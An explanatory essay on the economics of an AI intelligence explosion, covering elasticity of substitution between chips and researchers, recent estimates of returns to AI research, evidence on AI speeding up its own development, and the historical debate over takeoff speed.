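Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that keeps its costs down will use σ% more computing per employee. A standard formula then gives the total research effort:

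effort = [½ × chips^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × researchers^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The halves mean that chips and researchers matter equally at the start. (When σ is exactly 0 or 1, related formulas take over.) With chips fixed and effort starting at 1, adding researchers has these effects:

| σ | 100 times as many researchers | 1 million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
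| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the inputs are complements, and research effort has a ceiling no matter how many researchers the company adds. An explosion would then require each improvement to make the next one easier to find. But if that were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which seems implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

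In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated wages, headcount, the rental price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of that response gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that researchers can readily replace chips.

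They then repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its total computation, because useful experiments may have to grow as leading models do. The cost of each such experiment had risen faster than wages. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

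There are only 27 observations, and neither result is reliable enough to settle the question. The first version has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. The second version crudely assumes that every company had the same ratio of research to training compute in every year, a ratio Whitfill and Wu took from one press report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes.

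The ceiling also depends on the starting point. For a company with today's chips and a single, slow-witted researcher, setting σ to 0.5 with equal weights implies that a million brilliant colleagues would at most double its research effort, which can't be right. Equal weights are wrong here because the company is short of people and has more chips than it can use. If chips had a weight of 1% instead of 50%, the ceiling would be a hundredfold increase. So even if chips and researchers are complements, AI labour could produce a large burst of progress at a company where good ideas are scarcer than computing time.

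A σ of exactly 1 is a common compromise, but it doesn't produce agreement either. An online summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives continuous annual growth rates of 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, with about two-thirds of the weight on computing. Dividing output by input gives:

*r* = 1.1 ÷ (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

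That is the return when chips and staff both grow. If chips stop growing, only the researchers' share of the weight, one third, still counts, and *r* drops to about 0.3. Each doubling would then take more than four times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden also set σ to 1, but their median *r* is 1.2 because they use different evidence and add an allowance for AI becoming more capable as well as more efficient. The size of that allowance matters as much as the elasticity Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

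### More researchers or better ones?

Most of these models measure research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI objects to this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026. He points out that it implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

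Tadepalli divides AI's contribution into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and he calculates a separate *r* for each.

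For efficiency, he combined four estimates of how quickly the computation for a fixed task is falling, giving most attention to the cost of running models. As a continuous growth rate, the result is 0.92 a year (about 2.5×), compared with 0.86 (about 2.4×) for research staff:

*r* for efficiency = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

He measures capability with METR's time horizons. If the tasks in AI research vary in length as METR's do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously needed people. After removing the part of the trend due to more training compute, he gets an *r* of 3.45.

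Both numbers exceed 1, but their plausible ranges run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this is the share of combinations that would produce an explosion, not the probability of one. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

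His model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the chips needed for experiments and training. The need for those chips could stop an explosion even when both conditions hold, so on that account the 49% is more likely to be too high than too low. Although this is the newest estimate here, it still falls almost exactly at the threshold. Refining the theory further may not help much until companies publish better figures for how quickly efficiency is improving.

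### Is AI already accelerating its own progress?

AI now does enough research for economists to look for the feedback loop directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues multiply three quantities around the loop. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

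They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5 for the last term. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by that much.

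The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have required productivity to rise about ninefold.

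Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which strengthens the conclusion. Speeding people up at their tasks also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, since chips do part of the work, and this strengthens it further. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones.

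The answer of "not yet" is reasonable but has little margin, and the return to research is a weak point in the calculation. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research effort still grew threefold, the return would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would drop to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. Research effort has probably grown faster than that recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

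Other measurements from companies are clearer evidence that AI use is growing than that progress is speeding up. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better models. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. METR's review of Anthropic attributed 80% of a doubling in pace to AI, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is a large effect, but a one-time gain is different from a feedback loop in which AI progress keeps accelerating.

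Even a real acceleration might be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by almost half, and then progress stops until someone improves the other step. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast. AI is likely to help most where a computer can check the result quickly, so the early gains may come from speeding up such programs.

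### Does expensive mean gradual?

Long before anyone tried to estimate *r*, people argued about whether heavy investment would smooth the transition. The economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements by many organisations that copy and trade with one another, so that no single project would race ahead of the rest of the world. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argued similarly that when an ability is valuable and many people are trying to build it, somebody will build a worse version first. He expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to change the world before anyone builds AI that is excellent at it.

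Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter far more than the accumulation of small ones. If the crucial insight comes late, chips will already be cheap and plentiful, and the first system to use the insight can expand into all that hardware at once. In his 2013 paper, as quoted by Davidson and Houlden, he wrote that an intelligence explosion could last "months or years, or days or seconds".

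In this debate, a gradual takeoff can still be fast. Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubled over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Hanson thought machine intelligence might eventually make the economy double every month or faster. Both were mainly denying that one project would leap from obscurity to dominance.

Events since then support Hanson's and Christiano's views of how AI approaches human level. Investment has been enormous, and AI's share of research has grown through a series of imperfect models. But progress that starts smoothly can still become fast. In the first table's *r* = 3 row, software becomes 1,000 times as efficient in less than three months, even though progress is continuous and involves no sudden discovery.

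Heavy spending on research tends to slow the transition, because *r* is based on doublings of *cumulative* research effort. The more work people have already done, the more AI has to do to double it, and the easy improvements are gone. But heavy spending on chips tends to speed the transition up, because the chips can run AIs that do research. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power used to train a leading model in 2025 could have run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

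If people have done 50,000 person-years of relevant research when AI takes over the work, chips that can run the equivalent of a million good researchers would match all of it in 18 days, assuming the researchers never have to wait for experiments. But Eth and Davidson point out that the first capable systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to achieve what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then be worth only a few thousand experts, and three thousand experts would need almost 17 years to match the past work, unless efficiency improved along the way. The same cluster could therefore produce an abrupt transition or a slow one, depending on how much computation AI needs for an hour of good research.

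A late insight of the kind Yudkowsky expected would make the chips already installed matter even more. If someone found a method that needed a thousandth of the computation, a group with ten chips could do what had previously taken 10,000, while a developer with a million could do what had previously taken a billion, far more than anyone could buy. At the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Davidson and Houlden use, the developer would gain three years of progress as soon as it had retrained its models. If the same thousandfold gain came as ten successive doublings over several years, developers would use each one as it arrived, and there would be no sudden jump.

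The jump also requires a new method that suits existing hardware. A method that had to learn from one experience at a time might leave most of a large cluster idle.
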